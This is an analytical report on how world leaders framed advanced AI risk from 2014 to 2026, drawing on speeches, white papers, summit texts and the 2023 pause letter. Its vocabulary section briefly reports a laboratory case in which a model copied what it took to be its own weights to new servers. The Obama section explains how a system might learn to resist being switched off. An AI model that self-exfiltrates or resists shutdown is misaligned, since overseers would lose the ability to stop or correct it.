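# How heads of government have framed advanced AI risk, 2014 to 2026

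## Whose words count, and what is a frame?

In his *PM speech to the UN General Assembly* (2019), British prime minister Boris Johnson asked whether artificial intelligence would bring helpful robots or "pink eyed terminators". In November 2026 Andy Burnham, the current prime minister, warned a parliamentary committee that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. The MP Liam Byrne (2026) published the exchange as *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

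Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to machine-based systems that do tasks that usually take human intelligence, such as writing text. The worry that such systems might escape human control is about as old as computing. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) note that Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener both raised it. Governments commissioned this series of reports at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, England. National leaders came to the subject late. Between 2014 and 2022, the few who mentioned it mostly treated it as science fiction. In 2023, several spoke of human extinction. By 2025, leaders had shifted their emphasis to opportunity and competition. In September 2026, leaders of about twenty countries called for control of the most capable AI models, while the US president, Donald Trump, rejected international control.

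This report covers heads of government, presidents who hold executive power or take a leading part in foreign policy, and the president of the European Commission, the European Union's executive. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the September 2026 appeal published by the President of the Republic of Finland, shows how this definition applies. Its 22 names include two from Finland, and both count because the prime minister heads the government and the president, Alexander Stubb, has a leading part in foreign policy. Latvia's president is a borderline case. Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates put forward their foreign ministers, whose names count only as a sign of their governments' positions.

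This report includes ministers, UN officials and company heads where they spoke for a leader or influenced one. Oliver Dowden, Britain's deputy prime minister, was speaking for his government when he told the UN in September 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. UN secretary-general António Guterres, who is not a head of government, warned world leaders of an "existential threat" at Davos four months later. Both remarks appear in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal study of states' duty to regulate AI.

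### The vocabulary of advanced AI

*General-purpose AI* can do many kinds of tasks. A chatbot that can draft a letter, translate it into Thai and write a program to send it to customers is general-purpose, unlike a chess program. *Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the term covers different systems every few months.

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, so that a single system could do the work of both an accountant and a physicist, but definitions vary. Bengio and colleagues require performance that equals or surpasses people's on all or almost all cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and describes the term as "a constantly moving goalpost". *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) recounts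 a dispute from 2023, when a research team reported "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model. Critics largely agreed with the team about what the model did but disagreed about whether it counted towards AGI. A president who promises or dreads AGI without defining it therefore tells the public little about what to expect.

*Superintelligence* means AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. A system that could outdo the world's best mathematicians, biologists, lawyers and generals would qualify. Since September 2026 Trump has also used "super intelligence", in two words, as a name for AI in general, however capable the system is.

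*Catastrophic risk* is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or the breakdown of a society, such as an engineered disease that kills tens of millions. Some definitions require the harm to be more widespread. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), writing for the research organisation RAND about a 2022 US law, use "global catastrophic risk" only for incidents that would significantly harm or set back civilisation at a global scale.

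*Existential risk* is the chance of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's future. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom excluded disasters from which humanity could recover, such as a world war fought with conventional weapons. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would qualify even if it killed no one. US law, as published on GovInfo, covers only outcomes that would result in human extinction. Leaders seldom specify which sense they mean, and many say "existential" when they mean very serious.

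*Misuse* and *loss of control* can end in the same disaster. In misuse, people deliberately use AI to cause harm, as when a gang has a model write the software that locks a hospital's records for ransom. Bengio and colleagues report that criminals and state-associated attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations. In loss of control, AI systems act against human intentions in ways that people cannot stop or correct. For example, a company might order a system to shut down and find that it has already copied itself to machines the company cannot reach. Researchers have seen a small version of this in the laboratory. They presented a model with files described as its own code and weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and it copied them to new servers when it had the opportunity.

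Some experts think loss of control could end in extinction. Others find such outcomes implausible because they expect monitoring to catch the behaviour, or doubt that AI will ever acquire the necessary abilities. Bengio and colleagues separately treat a slower, passive loss of control, in which people hand over so many decisions that they can no longer take them back, without any machine acting against instructions. A leader who insists that "humans must stay in control" may have either kind in mind.

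### Framing, and six frames for AI risk

The standard account of framing comes from *Framing* (1993), by the political communication scholar Robert Entman. To frame something is to select some aspects of reality and make them more prominent in a text, so as to promote a definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgement and a remedy. In Entman's example, American reporters during the cold war identified foreign civil wars as the problem, blamed communist rebels, condemned the rebels as atheistic aggressors and recommended US support for the other side. A frame need not include all four elements, and one sentence can contain several of them, though many sentences contain none.

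Framing works partly through omission. Entman cites an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other offered a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Seventy-two per cent preferred the certain option. When the researchers instead said that 400 people would die under that option, without mentioning the 200 saved, only 22 per cent chose it. Entman also cautions that the presence of a frame in a text, such as a speech, does not guarantee that the audience adopts it.

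Six frames cover most of what leaders have told audiences about the dangers of advanced AI.

| Frame | Problem | Cause | Judgement | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science fiction | Robots turn on humanity | Films, and old myths about invention | The fear is amusing or far-fetched | None, or more faith in technology |
| Competition between states | A rival gets ahead | Foreign investment, or slow rules at home | Second place is dangerous | Money, chips, lighter regulation |
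| Present harms | Lost jobs, biased decisions, disinformation | Careless companies and weak law | Workers and citizens deserve better | Regulation, retraining, labels on AI content |
| Catastrophic misuse | An attack that kills on a mass scale | Terrorists, criminals or hostile states with capable models | Nobody should put such power in their hands | Safeguards, testing, limits on access |
| Loss of control | AI acts against human intentions and nobody can stop it | Capabilities that outgrow oversight | People must stay in charge | Independent tests, limits on capability, international agreement |
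| Unequal access | A few countries and firms hold the technology | Concentration of chips, data and money | The rest of the world is losing out unfairly | Shared computing power, training, a seat in the talks |

Other researchers have divided the subject differently. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) compares people who stress existential risk, "accelerationists" who want faster development, and critical scholars. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) cites a study of AI news that proposed four narratives: existential risk, accelerationism, immediate societal risks, and a balance of risks. These schemes suit campaigners and newspapers better than governments. Neither has a separate category for a state's fear of its rivals or a poorer country's fear of exclusion. A single category for existential risk would also combine misuse with loss of control, which call for different remedies.

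Opportunity is not a seventh frame, because it is not in itself a danger. When a leader warns against *missing* the opportunity, the passage belongs under competition if the fear is of a rival, and under unequal access if the complaint is about exclusion.

### Coding a passage: Johnson in 2019

The main argument of Johnson's speech contains all four of Entman's elements. The problem is technology that could keep "every citizen under round-the-clock surveillance", and the cause is that governments had been "caught unawares by the unintended consequences of the internet". The judgement is that this would be "an Orwellian world", and the remedy is "a common set of global principles" for new technology. Surveillance is not on the usual list of jobs, bias and disinformation, but this is still the present-harms frame because Johnson described surveillance as an emerging reality and said that real-time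 censorship already happened in some countries.

Johnson spent half a sentence on the terminators. He named a problem, the culling of the human race, but gave no cause or remedy, and a line or two later he moved on to "terrifying limbless chickens". This report classifies the remark as science fiction, but it would be a mistake to classify the whole speech on that basis.

A search for the word "control" would mislead a coder in the opposite direction. Johnson said that humanity had controlled its earlier inventions and that this was "not necessarily the case in the digital age". He went on to discuss data collection, censorship and automated decisions about mortgages, and most of what followed concerned what people might do to one another with the technology. Out of context, though, his remark about control could be mistaken for the warning Burnham gave seven years later. Entman makes a related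 criticism of researchers who count positive and negative terms without considering how prominent each one is or how they fit together.

### What each kind of source can show

Staff draft set speeches, often with input from other departments, so a speech is good evidence of a government's settled position but weaker evidence of the leader's private views. The UN General Debate, the yearly session at which nearly every country's leader or minister speaks, is especially useful because the occasion stays the same each year. A published text can still mislead about tone. The official version of Johnson's speech omits the delegates' laughs and baffled looks, which Dawn's *Limbless chickens, killer robots* (2019) described.

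Leaders are usually less guarded in interviews and under questioning, but Burnham was more cautious in his answers to the committee than in the quotation his office issued the same day. He told the committee that he had taken "considerable advice" before speaking, according to Byrne's transcript. He read out official advice that used the words "highly uncertain" and said he did not want to alarm anybody. In the quotation, published in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he said the world "is approaching a dangerous tipping point". ABC News described the world as already at that point in its headline, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Comparisons between leaders should therefore use the same kind of source for each, and the transcript where there is one.

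A declaration contains only what every signatory could accept. The Call asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution", which commits nobody to creating one. It also combines two frames, that AI must remain under "human direction, oversight and control" and that governments must act "without widening the gap between countries in access" to its benefits. Kenya and South Africa signed alongside Germany and Canada, which may explain the combination, but without the drafts an outsider cannot tell who asked for what. Lists of signatories also grow. At the launch, the President of the Republic of Finland's announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), reported 22 leaders from 20 countries. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reported 21 countries and the European Commission.

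Social media posts are quick and personal, and can come closest to showing a leader's first reaction. But aides write some of them, and few are long enough to give a cause and a remedy as well as a warning.

A leader's silence is harder to interpret than any of these. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026) draws on 35 speeches, press releases and statements by African governments and the African Union from 2023 to 2026, and finds that statements with AI as their central subject remain scarce. A leader missing from such a collection may have no view, may have had no occasion to give one, or may have given it briefly in a speech about something else, which a collection of speeches about AI would not include.

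Translation is a further difficulty, even with a short text from a careful office. The Call's English title is a request for "control" of "frontier" models. The Finnish title uses *hallinta*, which can mean control or management (*riskienhallinta* is the ordinary Finnish word for risk management), and replaces "frontier" with words that simply mean "most developed". A Finnish reader could take the Finnish title as a milder request.

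### Turning points, 2014 to 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2014 | Nick Bostrom publishes the book *Superintelligence* |
| 1 September 2017 | Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, tells students that whoever leads in AI will rule the world |
| 24 September 2019 | Boris Johnson mentions terminators at the UN |
| 30 November 2022 | The US company OpenAI releases the chatbot ChatGPT |
| 30 May 2023 | Researchers and company heads sign a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI |
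| 26 October 2023 | Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, warns that humanity could, in extreme cases, lose control of AI |
| 1–2 November 2023 | Britain hosts the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park |
| 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea and Britain hold the second summit, in Seoul |
| 10–11 February 2025 | France hosts the AI Action Summit in Paris |
| 16–20 February 2026 | India hosts the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi |
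| 21 September 2026 | Signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission issue *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* |
| September 2026 | Donald Trump rejects international control of AI |
| 30 November 2026 | Andy Burnham warns Parliament about AI that improves itself |

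## What did leaders say before ChatGPT?

The prominent warnings of 2014 and 2015 came from outside government. In *Superintelligence*, published in July 2014, Bostrom argued that a machine far more capable than people might pursue goals its makers never intended, and that people might then be unable to correct it. In October, Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that developing AI was like "summoning the demon". In December, the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". In January 2015, Musk and Hawking joined AI researchers in signing an open letter that called for research on keeping AI beneficial.

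No head of government appears to have answered these warnings publicly in 2014 or 2015. Barack Obama did so in October 2016, in an interview with the technology magazine Wired. Over the next three years, four other leaders said enough about AI to allow a comparison.

| Leader | Occasion | Main frames | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barack Obama, United States | Wired interview, published 12 October 2016 | Present harms and misuse, with science fiction for general AI | Research, light regulation, better cyber defence, changes to how society shares work and income |
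| Vladimir Putin, Russia | Televised lesson for schoolchildren, 1 September 2017 | Competition between states | No monopoly on AI; Russia would share its knowledge |
| Theresa May, Britain | World Economic Forum, Davos, 25 January 2018 | Present harms | Retraining, a data ethics centre, shared international rules |
| Emmanuel Macron, France | Wired interview, late March 2018 | Present harms and competition | Public investment, transparent algorithms |
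| Boris Johnson, Britain | UN General Assembly, 24 September 2019 | Present harms | Global principles, a summit in London |

### Obama and the two kinds of AI

In August 2016, Obama spoke at the White House with Joi Ito, director of the MIT Media Lab, and Scott Dadich, editor-in-chief of Wired, according to Futurism's *Obama*. Wired published the conversation online on 12 October, MIT News reported. The White House also issued a long report, dated the same day, giving the government's official position on AI.

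In the interview, Obama separated "specialized AI", which uses algorithms to work out complex tasks, from the "generalized AI" of science fiction, in which computers become smarter than people and conclude that "we're not all that useful". The computers then either drug people to keep them happy or "we're in the Matrix", a reference to the 1999 film in which machines imprison humanity in a simulated world. Obama's impression from his top science advisers was that such machines were "still a reasonably long way away", but he thought them worth considering because they raised questions about choice and free will that also mattered for specialized AI. Chorus.fm's *Barack Obama on AI, Medical Research, Self Driving Cars and the Future* reproduces these remarks.

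Obama had clearly heard the warnings about superintelligent machines. He said that "all of us have spoken to folks like Elon Musk" about them, and that it would be prudent to think about benchmarks that would show general intelligence "developing on the horizon". If it took three or five decades to arrive, he said, people's children or grandchildren would "see it coming and figure it out". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that had worried about superintelligence for years, quoted this answer in its *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016).

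Ito suggested that general AI would need a dozen or two breakthroughs, and that people could watch for them. Obama replied, laughing, that "you just have to have somebody close to the power cord", ready to pull it out of the wall. The joke assumed, as his serious answer had, that people would recognise the moment to act and would be able to switch the machine off. Some researchers already doubted the second assumption. A system that earns a reward for finishing a task loses that reward if someone switches it off, so it may learn to prevent the interruption. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, at Oxford, named this problem as a research priority when the White House asked for outside advice that summer.

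Obama told his security team, "don't worry as much yet about machines taking over the world". The words "as much" and "yet" are easy to leave out when quoting him, but they leave room for some worry at the time and more later. For the time being, he wanted the team to concentrate on hostile states and other groups breaking into computer systems. Nextgov's *Obama Discusses His Artificial Intelligence Fears* (2016) took the quote from a video of the conversation, which includes both qualifiers.

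Obama had just associated general AI with films, but he also described how specialised AI could cause a nuclear disaster. Uproxx quotes him imagining an algorithm with the instruction "Go penetrate the nuclear codes and figure out how to launch some missiles." If that was its only job and it could teach itself, he said, "then you've got problems". He did not specify who would give the instruction. He was discussing hostile attackers, which makes this an example of catastrophic misuse, although a self-teaching program that pursues a single goal also resembles the machines in Bostrom's book.

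In a passage that the security expert Bruce Schneier reprinted as *President Obama Talks About AI Risk, Cybersecurity, and More* (2016), Obama compared cyberattacks to pandemics, which no wall can keep out. He wanted the equivalent of a public health system for cybersecurity, with early warnings and quick responses, and thought the same model would help with "the AI threats".

### The White House report

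The National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the US government, gave the official view in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The council described the fear that superintelligent machines might leave humans "no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst", but concluded that such long-term concerns "should have little impact on current policy".

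One reason was that the council agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts, that general AI was at least decades away. In the covering letter, Obama's science adviser, John Holdren, and his chief technology officer, Megan Smith, called it "very unlikely" that machines would match people's broad intelligence within 20 years. The council pointed to a long history of excessive optimism about AI. The AI pioneer Herb Simon had predicted in 1957 that a computer would outplay humans at chess within a decade, but it took 40 years. The council was also not certain that a machine able to improve itself would set off explosive growth in intelligence. It thought progress might stay gradual even after machines had overtaken people.

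The council's other reason, which did not depend on a date, was that the right policies in the near to medium term were "almost exactly the same" whether or not the fears were justified. It said governments could best prepare for extreme risks by dealing with existing privacy, security and safety problems while funding research into more capable systems.

The council's conclusion that human-level AI was "very unlikely" by 2036 was stronger than its evidence. It cited a survey in which half of the AI researchers who responded thought human-level AI at least 50 per cent likely by 2040. That result is hard to reconcile with the council's conclusion unless nearly all of the probability fell between 2036 and 2040. A footnote gives expert estimates ranging from 2030 to centuries away.

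The argument about policy was better, at least for 2016. A government that took extinction seriously might want a treaty or limits on the most capable systems, which would make little sense if the fear was groundless. But in 2016 no general-purpose system was worth limiting, and the obvious first step was research, which the council recommended. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had more reason than most to object, called the result "very promising".

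In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* (2016), Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, objected to a comparison between the promise of AI and that of mobile computing. He instead compared AI to the first appearance of life on Earth and the evolution of the human brain, and he suspected that officials knew better but did not want to alarm the public.

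The Obama administration worried most about AI's effect on jobs. Obama told Wired that most people were asking whether a machine would take their job, not worrying about the singularity, the hypothetical point at which machines surpass human intelligence. He feared that AI could suppress wages and increase inequality, though he was "on the optimistic side" about new jobs replacing old ones. Alba's (2016) Wired piece on the economic part of the conversation was headlined *We Must Remake Society in the Coming Age of AI*. In December the White House published a second report, *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016), which warned of disruption to "the current livelihoods of millions of Americans". In his last weeks in office, Obama called for better education and stronger unions and admitted there were "no quick fixes" (Robotics & Automation News, 2017).

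### Putin's two remarks

Putin made his best-known statement on AI during a lesson for schoolchildren in Yaroslavl at the start of the Russian school year. He said that whoever becomes the leader in AI "will be the ruler of the world" (Associated Press, *Putin*, 2017).

Putin also told the pupils that AI brought threats that were hard to predict, that it would be "strongly undesirable" for anyone to gain a monopoly, and that Russia would share its knowledge as it shared its nuclear technology. Meyer (2017), in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*, corrected outlets that had reported a Russian plan to take over the world with AI. Putin had described a danger and offered to share Russia's knowledge as the remedy, but only if Russia led in AI.

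The Kremlin's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017) contains only Putin's opening remarks, which do not mention AI or include the famous "ruler" line. He told an expected online audience of more than a million schoolchildren that some countries had larger populations and more advanced technology than Russia, that competition was "always strong", and that Russia needed to make new advances to keep its sovereignty. He was talking about careers and wanted the children to choose theirs early. The "ruler" remark closely fits this theme of national rivalry and belongs in the competition frame.

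Three weeks later, on 21 September, Putin toured the Moscow offices of Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, and asked its chief executive, Arkady Volozh, when AI would "eat us", according to Big Think's *Putin Weighs in on Artificial Intelligence and Elon Musk Is Alarmed*. In *Yandex forecasts industrial revolution in 2020s*, from the Russian state news agency TASS, he asks when artificial intelligence will "consume" human intelligence. The first wording sounds like a question about survival and the second could be about obsolescence, so it is unclear from the English reports which he meant.

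Volozh hoped it would never happen. He pointed out that an excavator digs better than a person with a shovel, yet excavators do not eat anyone. "They don't think," Putin replied. Putin's objection was fair. People have lived safely beside stronger and faster machines because those machines make no plans of their own, and the worry about superintelligence is that it would. Of the five leaders in the table, Putin came closest to making that argument, but only in half a minute of banter on a company tour. He did not say what would cause the danger or how to prevent it, and he did not pursue the point.

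Musk responded to the "ruler" remark rather than to the exchange at Yandex, tweeting that competition for superiority in AI could cause a third world war. The danger he described now came from governments, unlike in his earlier warning about "summoning the demon".

### Bias, jobs and falling behind

In *PM's speech at Davos 2018*, British prime minister Theresa May spoke about AI to business and political leaders. She described people who have done a job for twenty years and discover that nobody will need it in future. She said her government would set up a retraining scheme and an institute to teach coding. She also wanted international rules to ensure that algorithms did not "perpetuate the human biases of their developers", and a new Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation to work on those rules with other countries.

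May also mentioned people's fear that those with "malevolent intentions" would exploit new technology. When she returned to the subject, she discussed terrorist videos and child abuse on social media rather than weapons or cyberattacks. She did not mention the possibility of machines escaping human control, although she praised DeepMind, a London company whose founders had set out to build AGI, as an example of British business success. She concluded that the risks "do not outweigh the opportunities".

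Macron sounded more worried and described a larger threat, telling Wired that AI could jeopardise democracy and "totally dismantle our national cohesion and the way we live together". His example was narrower than that language suggests. Medical records could transform health care or end up in the hands of companies that would abuse them. Axios' *Macron on how AI will shape the future, and threaten democracy* (2018) also reports his promise to guarantee that algorithms would not discriminate by age or gender, because he thought citizens who distrusted AI would eventually reject it. He was "dead against" letting AI decide to kill, since someone had to bear responsibility, and he dismissed cars without any human driver as "pure imagination".

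To counter bias, Macron said the French state would publish its algorithms and expect companies that took public money to do the same. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US privacy group, noted this with approval in *French President* (2018). It recalled that Angela Merkel, the German chancellor, had made a similar complaint in 2016, when she said that algorithms people could not inspect would distort their perception and narrow the information they received.

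Macron was also afraid of losing. He gave the interview around the launch of a national strategy that committed €1.5 billion over five years and aimed, in WIRED's summary, to start catching up with the United States and China. He said in the launch speech on 29 March that the AI revolution would not happen in 50 or 60 years because it was "happening right now", according to Digital Watch's *French president launches national AI strategy*. Macron was describing a change in the economy that had already begun. Obama also believed that change was under way, and his estimate of three to five decades was for when machines would match people.

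The two European leaders therefore had a problem that Obama had mostly not faced. They wanted to regulate the technology but also to persuade its makers to come to London or Paris. May promised to be a world leader in "innovation-friendly regulation", and Macron argued that protecting people from bias would itself sustain innovation by maintaining public support for it. Neither had much reason to warn about superintelligence, since that would have frightened investors without helping anyone who had lost a job.

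### Johnson, and what the G20 agreed

Most of these worries were familiar by the time Johnson spoke at the UN in September 2019, and his speech repeated several of them more vividly. He warned that algorithms might decide who got an operation, and asked, "How do you plead with an algorithm?" He also described a future Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, that would "pretend to take orders" while watching its owner, and the danger in that example was what somebody would do with the recording.

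UN News' *UK's Johnson warns of dystopian digital future* (2019) nevertheless described the speech as mainly about "the looming threat of artificial intelligence run amok", apparently because Johnson had mentioned terminators.

Just after mentioning the terminators, Johnson traced such suspicion of new technology from Prometheus, whom Zeus punished for giving people fire, to the belief in 1829 that passengers could not survive the speed of a steam train. He then turned to opponents of vaccination and declared, "I totally reject this anti-scientific pessimism." This was much harsher than anything said by Obama, who had set general AI aside because experts thought it distant. Johnson grouped the killer robot with superstitions without discussing whether anyone could build one.

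He asked for a common set of global principles, though one already existed. At Osaka in June 2019, the leaders of the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, had welcomed AI principles that their ministers had adopted earlier that month. Putin, Macron and May were there, as were Trump, whose first-term policy aimed to preserve American leadership in AI, and Xi Jinping, who had said in 2018 that AI must be safe and controllable.

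The ministers took the principles from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries. The non-binding principles asked for AI that benefits people and the planet, respects human rights and fairness, can be explained, works safely, and has someone accountable for it. They came closest to addressing loss of control in the passage on rights and values, which asked for safeguards such as a "capacity for human determination". The safety principle covered normal use, foreseeable misuse and "other adverse conditions", much as a safety standard for ordinary machinery might. The OECD added only in 2024 that people should be able to override or safely decommission a system that behaves in undesired ways.

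The Osaka text shows how widely leaders shared the emphasis on present harms. It is poor evidence of what any of them privately feared, because twenty governments had to agree on it. Still, nobody seems to have thought that a statement on AI had to mention extinction, although some of the same governments thought so four years later.

### Dismissal or reasonable judgement?

Most AI researchers would have supported the leaders and given an answer similar to Obama's. In 2016, Stephen Smith replied to a White House inquiry on behalf of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main professional society. He wrote that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence as Bostrom presented it. He thought the public had wrongly concluded that machines had general intelligence after programs won at quiz shows and the board game Go. Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen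 Center, a Washington think tank, told the same inquiry that "fanciful doomsday scenarios" belonged in science fiction novels and school debating clubs.

Leaders also had considerable reason to be calm about the systems of the time. The best image-recognition programs had cut their error rate on a standard test from 26 per cent in 2011 to 3.5 per cent in 2015, below the human rate of 5 per cent, but they could not hold a conversation or book a train. Biased decisions and lost jobs, by contrast, were affecting voters or soon would. Leaders have limited time, and it would be unfair to blame May for focusing on retraining rather than on systems that did not exist.

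The forecast's timing has aged badly, though. In 2016 the council saw "a broad chasm" between narrow and general AI, and general-purpose models have since crossed much of it with half of Holdren and Smith's 20 years still to run. A forecast can be sensible on the available evidence and still be wrong, so the more serious criticism is of how leaders handled the uncertainty. When half of the researchers in a survey gave at least even odds of human-level AI by 2040, a careful government would want a plan in case they were right. Obama at least outlined one, which was to fund research, agree on benchmarks and watch, but the other leaders did not.

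The monitoring part of the plan failed. When the White House asked researchers how a government could tell that general AI was approaching, the signs they suggested included one system handling broader and less structured tasks, and a single method replacing many separate ones. The most common suggestion was transfer learning, in which a program applies what it has learned in one area to another. In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that could write essays, translate, and produce simple computer code without separate training for each task. It made many mistakes, but it was a step towards all of those milestones. No head of government appears to have publicly commented on it.

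The British government's National AI Strategy, published on 22 September 2021, fourteen months before ChatGPT, was mostly about skills, investment and regulation. But in it the government said it took "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously. "Non-aligned" means having goals that conflict with what people want. The government also promised to assess long-term AI safety across departments. Five years earlier, by contrast, the White House had advised that loss of control should hardly affect policy.

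Johnson, Liz Truss and, for the last five weeks, Rishi Sunak served as prime minister during those fourteen months. None of them appears to have repeated the point in a major speech. Johnson addressed the UN again on the day the strategy came out, but he was talking about climate change when he compared humanity to a sixteen-year-old, old enough to do itself fatal harm, and said it was time to grow up.

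## How did extinction enter leaders' speeches in 2023?

OpenAI released ChatGPT a month before 2023 began. The chatbot could answer questions, draft essays and write simple programs in ordinary conversation, so leaders could try a general-purpose system on their phones instead of having to imagine one. By a widely repeated estimate, it had 100 million users before the end of January. On 14 March, OpenAI released GPT-4, a stronger model that scored among the top tenth of candidates on a simulated US bar exam.

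### The pause letter and the white paper

The open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) was in the news on 29 March. It came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on threats to human survival. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. If the laboratories would not agree quickly, it called on governments to "institute a moratorium".

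Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, signed the call for an AI pause. So did Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and later led the *International AI Safety Report*. Three researchers from Google's DeepMind also signed, but at first nobody from OpenAI did, according to The Decoder's *Musk, Wozniak, Bengio, business leaders and scientists call for AI pause*.

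The signatories made much of their case in four questions. Two were about propaganda and lost jobs, concerns that Theresa May or Emmanuel Macron could have raised in 2018. The other two were whether to build "nonhuman minds" that might replace people, and whether to "risk loss of control of our civilization". The signatories argued that the laboratories were racing to build systems that even their makers could not reliably control, and that "unelected tech leaders" should not make such decisions. They did not use the word "extinction" or claim that GPT-4 was about to escape. To show how far the models had come, they cited the paper that had reported "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4. Besides the pause, they wanted new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, legal liability for harm and public money for safety research.

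The same day, Michelle Donelan, Britain's science and technology secretary, presented Parliament with the UK Government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), a white paper, or formal policy statement. She did not intend to introduce new legislation at first. Existing regulators would each apply five principles, including safety, fairness and accountability, in their own fields. In her foreword she mentioned physical harm, national security and mental health as possible risks, and compared AI to satnavs and streaming services, which had "all carried risks at one time or another". GBH's *Tech leaders urge a pause in the out-of-control artificial intelligence race* (2023) discussed both documents and noted the British promise to avoid "heavy-handed legislation which could stifle innovation".

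The white paper mentioned existential risk once, in a box about how officials would assess risks that fall between regulators' remits. A new central team would monitor "low probability" but high-impact risks, such as existential risk from AGI. The next paragraph explained that a pro-innovation approach meant "tolerating a certain degree of risk". A Cambridge researcher quoted in *Response to AI Regulation White Paper*, from the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), found the mention "encouraging".

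The mention continued a line of thinking from the National AI Strategy of 2021, and officials had finished the white paper before the pause letter became news, so the letter did not prompt it. Donelan also said that AI was "no longer the stuff of science fiction", according to Professional Security, but she was arguing for rules on a fast-moving industry and did not mention machines escaping control.

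### Biden: "It could be"

Joe Biden, the US president, met his science advisers on 4 April, six days after the letter made the news. According to the White House's *Remarks by President Biden in Meeting with the President's Council of Advisors* (2023), he spoke of risks "to our society, to our economy, to our national security", and named bias and disinformation. As a warning, he pointed to social media, which he said had harmed young people's mental health because it lacked safeguards. He also repeated his February State of the Union request for a law to limit the personal data that technology companies collect.

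When he had finished, a reporter asked whether he thought AI was dangerous. "It remains to be seen," Biden said. "It could be."

VentureBeat's *Biden says U.S. must address potential risks of AI* connected the remarks to the letter because of their timing. Biden did not mention the letter or address any of its demands. His prepared remarks fit the present-harms frame. His answer to the reporter was too short to fit any frame, though it left open a possibility that Barack Obama's advisers had thought too remote to affect policy.

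Biden sounded more certain a month later. On 4 May, Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic at the White House, and Biden came in briefly. "What you're doing has enormous potential and enormous danger," he told them, in a video that AP found on his Twitter account. He said he hoped they could "educate us" about what was most needed to protect society, as MeriTalk's *White House Convenes Tech CEOs, Scolds on AI Responsibility* also reported.

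Neither remark is in the official account of the meeting. The White House (2023) wrote that Biden had "dropped by" to stress that companies must make sure their products are safe before releasing them. The account also listed "current and potential" risks to safety, security, civil rights, privacy, jobs and democratic values. Biden's staff posted a blunter version on social media the same day, so a researcher who relied only on the more careful official account would conclude that he had not called AI dangerous.

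The blunt version is still weak evidence that Biden feared extinction. He named no particular danger or cause, and he turned to the people building the technology for the remedy. The official list and his own remarks in April suggest that he had several harms in mind, most of them familiar.

### What the G7 left out

Two weeks later, Biden, Rishi Sunak and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, met in Hiroshima at the annual summit of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies in which the European Union also takes part. The Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *G7 summit calls for international AI standards* quotes a remark at the summit that AI was "very much seizing the attention of leaders".

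This would be hard to guess from the communiqué the G7 leaders issued on 20 May. In the preamble, which IEU Monitoring (2023) reproduced, they promised to advance discussions on "inclusive" AI governance and on making their different rules compatible, with "trustworthy AI" as the goal. The main passage on AI is part of one long paragraph headed "Digital", which also covers quantum computing and the metaverse, the idea of shared virtual worlds (G7, 2023).

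The leaders recognised a need to "immediately take stock of the opportunities and challenges of generative AI", meaning systems that produce text, images and other content. They told their ministers to set up the Hiroshima AI process, a working group that would hold discussions by the end of the year. They suggested five topics:

- governance
- intellectual property, including copyright
- transparency
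- foreign manipulation of information, including disinformation
- responsible use.

The passage does not mention catastrophe, loss of control, or AI-assisted attacks with biological or other weapons. The word "safety" appears first in a list of democratic values, just before "protection from online harassment", and then in a sentence about technology companies that goes on to mention the sexual exploitation of children. In both places it means roughly what it would in a law about social media. The leaders also accepted that their approaches to trustworthy AI "may vary", which allowed the EU to continue with binding rules while Britain and others avoided them.

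As at the G20's Osaka summit, every member had to agree to the text. Officials negotiate most of it before the leaders arrive, and the G7's digital ministers had already met at the end of April to settle much of the AI policy. The omission is therefore better evidence of the seven governments' written positions by early May than of what their leaders discussed at the summit. Still, the pause letter had been public for seven weeks, and no government had insisted on a sentence about the letter's central fear.

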